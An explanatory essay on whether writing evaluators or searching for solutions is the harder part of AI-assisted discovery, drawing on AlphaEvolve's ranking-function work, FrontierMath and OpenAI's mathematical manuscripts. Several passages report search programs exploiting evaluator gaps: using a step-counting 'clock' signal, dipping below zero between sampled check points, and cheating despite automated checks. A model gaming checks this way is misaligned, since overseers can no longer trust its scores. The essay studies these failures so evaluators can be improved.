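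Gergely Bérczi, a geometer, was working on singularities, which are points where a curve or surface isn't smooth, such as where a curve crosses itself. Mathematicians try to remove them with a series of blow-ups. Each blow-up replaces a point, or a larger set of points, with the directions leading through it, which can separate crossing branches. To prove that the series ends, they look for a ranking function, which gives each singularity a rank that falls with every blow-up. If the ranks are whole numbers, they can't fall forever.

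Such functions exist for ordinary numbers, but nobody has found a general one for number systems of positive characteristic, in which adding together a certain prime number of 1s gives 0.

Bérczi built a simplified simulator of blow-ups and chose 26 numerical invariants to describe each singularity. AlphaEvolve then searched for a function that turned the 26 numbers into a rank, and the evaluator counted how often the rank broke the rules. He carried out roughly eleven runs, lasting from three hours to two days, and revised the set-up between them:

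| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Some early functions used a count of the pieces added by earlier blow-ups, which grows with time whatever happens to the singularity | The function receives only data about the current state, and must give the same answer twice for the same input |
| Useful ranks often stayed level or rose for a few steps before falling | The best rank so far must improve at least once every five steps |
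| On a broad set of test cases, the best function solved only 14 and broke the rules 1,668 times | The test covers only dimension 4 and characteristic 3 |
| A function with no violations on 71 cases gave ranks with decimals, which can keep falling forever | The ranks must be whole numbers |
| A whole-number function with no violations on the same 71 cases failed on a new case that GPT-5.2 Pro found | The test grows to 100 cases, including the new one |

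After the last change, AlphaEvolve took about four hours to find a function with no violations on any of the 100 cases. Bérczi conjectures that the function works more widely, but acknowledges that the evidence covers only finitely many cases.

The second change shows how a goal can improve through use. A rank that goes 9, 7, 8, 8, 6 breaks Bérczi's original rule, because it rises from 7 to 8, but satisfies the new one. If the ranks are whole numbers, the weaker rule is still enough to prove that the process ends.

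He reports that the most time-consuming part was "not tuning the model, but iterating on these design choices", which included the test cases, invariants, penalties and stopping rules. The invariants also limit which ranking functions AlphaEvolve can write, so choosing them was partly work on the generator.

Even the final test may have a fault. One of the original 71 cases is z³ + x⁶ + w⁶. Under the rules in the paper, four steps reduce it to z³, and no later step changes it. Because z is still present, the simulator doesn't count the case as finished and continues to step 30. During those extra steps, only one of the 26 invariants changes, a running total of the multiplicities of pieces added by blow-ups, which goes up by 3 at each step. A function can keep improving its rank on this case only by using that total to count steps.

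If the code follows the published rules, the perfect scores therefore depend partly on a signal that acts as a clock, much like the one Bérczi had tried to exclude. A reader who saw only the scores would have no reason to suspect this. Bérczi included the data that carries this signal because, in real geometry, it records what earlier blow-ups have done. He also warns that the simulator does not model the geometry faithfully.

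### Set-up time and missing hours

Other AlphaEvolve projects needed much less preparation. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that preparing each of its 67 problems usually took no more than a few hours. Most of the problems came from the mathematical literature and asked for a bound on some quantity, so mathematicians had already decided what to measure.

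Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of verifier, their word for the evaluator, critical to the results. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. An obvious score is the number of touching pairs, but AlphaEvolve did better with a score based on the distances between cylinders. Suppose that seven cylinders form 21 pairs and that 20 of them touch. The obvious score is 20 whether the remaining pair is a metre or a millimetre apart, while a score based on distance improves as the two cylinders move closer.

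Some of their verifiers also had gaps. For example, if a function must never be negative but the verifier checks it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, a program can raise its score by letting the function dip below zero between those points.

The generator needed expert help too. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem, because the advice in the prompt strongly affected the results. In one problem, they asked for a small set of points with a certain property. AlphaEvolve found much smaller sets as soon as they told it what size was possible, even though the sets were scored the same way as before.

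Recorded working hours would be the best way to compare the two kinds of work. Bäuerle and colleagues logged every experiment and its running time, but don't report how participants divided their time. Bérczi also gives running times but not working hours. When he remarks on the most time-consuming part, he is comparing designing the test with tuning a model that Google DeepMind had already built, so his remark can't show that evaluation is harder than building a search from scratch.

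The answer also depends on who built the search system. In an invented example, the system takes 200,000 hours to build and each evaluator takes 20, so the evaluators take more time in total only after 10,000 problems. But for a user who didn't have to build the system, writing the evaluator can be most of the work on the first problem. AlphaEvolve's users and developers could therefore disagree about which part is harder and both be right.

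### When the criterion is exact

The rules of chess determine who has won, so the criterion for success was never in doubt. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a computer could play the game, but no program beat the world champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997. In Go, which also has exact rules, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players, in 2016.

Deep Blue and AlphaGo couldn't search every line of play to the end of the game, so they also needed an evaluator to estimate who was ahead in unfinished positions. The Deep Blue team wrote one and tuned it with the help of strong players. Nobody had managed to write a good one for Go, so AlphaGo learned one from positions in finished games. Building these evaluators was hard, but the rules defined winning, so it was already clear what the evaluators should predict. A program could also play as many games as it needed for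 training and find out who won each one. A program that composes melodies can't generate correct judgments to train on in this way.

Formal proof has a similar history. Nicolaas de Bruijn began work on Automath, a language for proofs that a computer can check, in 1967. Computers could check proofs of hard theorems long before they were any good at finding them. Two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, did not reach silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad until 2024.

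Proofs in ordinary prose are harder to check. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that in June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao considered olympiad problems too hard for AI, partly because nobody could hire enough people to grade long proofs for training. The following month, OpenAI announced that a model writing in prose had solved five of the six olympiad problems, as graded by three former medallists. The shortage of graders was evidently less of an obstacle than Tao had expected, but it hasn't disappeared. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether research-level proofs are correct without expert review.

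Progress has been fast on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level maths problems with answers that a program can check. The best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The comparison is approximate because the first score is for the original 50 problems and the second is for a corrected set of 43. But the corrections don't explain a rise of that size, so the main obstacle in 2025 was the models' limited ability to find the answers.

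Even this criterion needed repair. Epoch AI says its June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A program can compare two answers exactly and still mark a correct solution wrong if a person supplied the wrong answer.

These cases count against any general claim that evaluation is harder than search. Boden's claim was about values that people struggle to state, whereas the rules of chess define exactly who has won. A program that had to find beautiful games would need another criterion, because the rules don't cover beauty.

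### The 722 manuscripts

People can test a proof exactly and still not know which theorems are worth proving. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. People therefore made value judgements both in choosing the problems and in choosing which results to publish.

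These numbers don't give a success rate. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that the manuscripts form 372 families, each of which can include consequences and alternative proofs of the main result. OpenAI may also have left out correct proofs that it considered unimportant.

Checking the proofs is a large task. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, while experts may need months or years to review a major result. If a referee needed just one 40-hour week for each manuscript, all 722 would take about 14 years of full-time work. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many of the results, which greatly reduces this work, but someone still has to check that each formal statement means what the manuscript claims. thezvi (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI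 soon withdrew three of the manuscripts, none of which had Lean proofs.

Mathematicians had already agreed that the problems behind many of the results were important. thezvi cites a count by Proof of Atlas that the release solves 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. The results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which the company had published in August, also all concern long-standing open problems. A problem's fame is a good criterion because many people have already thought about why the answer would matter, but it can't help to choose between questions that nobody has asked before. thezvi argues that nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures.

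Language models can rank the results, but the ranking depends on the model. thezvi quotes a person who asked GPT 6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 to rank mathematical discoveries from the previous three years. The October release accounted for 81% of the discoveries in one ranking and 59% of Fable 5.1's top 100. These figures suggest that the release was important, but they don't show that the models can judge a new question as well as a famous one.

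A proof checker also does not test for other things that mathematicians value. Lean, for example, accepts a proof whether or not it credits earlier work. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results from August used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

Some mathematicians dispute that solving an open problem quickly is always good. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), writes that a mere rumour of work on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its potential. Researchers may then stop sharing promising ideas. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes an open letter in which more than two dozen Fields Medal winners warned that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics.

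Suppose two programs prove the same theorem. One uses a thousand pages of cases, and the other introduces an idea that also solves ten related problems. If the only criterion is whether the theorem is proved, both get full marks. Mathematicians who want understanding would prefer the second proof, but an engineer who only needs the theorem to be true might not care. As search gets better at finding proofs, more of the remaining decisions are about which proof to prefer.

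### Can models write the evaluators?

If models can prove theorems, they may also be able to write evaluation functions. Eureka, a system that Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues published in 2023, was an early success. It prompted GPT-4 to write reward functions, which score a simulated robot's behaviour during training. It then trained robots with several of these functions, measured how well the robots did the task, and prompted GPT-4 to improve the best function. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

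The researchers still had to supply the final measure of success, such as the distance a walking robot covered. That measure is easy to write but gives little help to a robot that keeps falling over, so experts add rewards for things like balance and smooth movement. Eureka automated the harder job of writing these added rewards. It shows that a model can do much of the work of evaluation when people can easily measure the final result.

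Newer systems can draft the whole evaluator and help test it. In the AlphaEvolve study, participants described a problem in a chat, and an assistant wrote the problem statement, the initial program and the evaluation function. A model given a separate prompt then checked the draft for known ways of cheating. One mathematician said they would have got nowhere if they had had to write the code. Bérczi also used language models to write much of his evaluation code, and GPT-5.2 Pro found the cases on which his ranking functions failed.

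In the team's internal tests, the generated set-ups weren't always right at first, and participants still found programs that cheated despite the automatic check. Bäuerle and colleagues describe many of their tools as simple first versions and acknowledge that there is limited evidence that they work.

A faulty draft can still be useful. One participant avoided thinking too long about what to ask for, because it seemed easier to see what the assistant guessed and then correct it. This is a practical answer to Polanyi's problem, since people who can't state a criterion may still notice when a proposed one is wrong. As models get better at guessing what people want, people should need to make fewer corrections.

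The user's work can't fall to zero unless something other than the user can tell a right guess from a wrong one. For the walking robot, measuring the distance it travels does this. For a melody, a model could write a hundred scoring functions in a minute, but choosing among them would require the listener's verdict or a trustworthy prediction of it. Having a model write the scoring function therefore saves the most work when good results are already easy to recognize, and less when people don't yet know what they want.

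### Finding the bottleneck in a project

A simple test is to take a candidate that people already know to be good, such as the best published solution, and compare it with the best one from the search. People should choose between them without seeing the scores:

| | People prefer the known candidate | People prefer the search's candidate |
|---|---|---|
| The known candidate scores higher | The search is the bottleneck | The evaluator is wrong |
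| The search's candidate scores higher | The evaluator is wrong | Neither part has failed this test |

In the top left cell, the evaluator ranks the better candidate higher, but the search can't find one as good. Georgiev and colleagues saw this when AlphaEvolve failed to match the best constructions in the literature. In the bottom left cell, more computing power is likely to produce more candidates that people don't want.

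The test needs a known good candidate, and one comparison can mislead, so it helps to ask some further questions:

1. Do people agree about which candidates are better? If they consistently disagree, the project must first decide whose judgement counts.
2. Does a random sample of the generator's output contain anything good? If people find good candidates that the evaluator rejected, the evaluator needs work. If they find none even in a large sample, the generator probably does.
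3. What happens with ten times as many candidates? If people prefer the new winners, the search was holding the project back. If only the scores improve, the evaluator was.
4. Do most candidates get the same score? The criterion may be correct but give the search no direction, as with the count of touching cylinders. The remedy can be a more gradual score or a generator that needs less guidance.
5. What did the last ten revisions change? A log of the hours spent on prompts, programs, test cases and scoring would show where the effort goes. It should list work on guiding the search separately from decisions about what is good.
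6. If the search reached a perfect score tomorrow, would anyone still have to decide whether the result was worth having? For a sorting program, probably not. For a theorem that nobody had asked about, a mathematician would still have to read it and decide.
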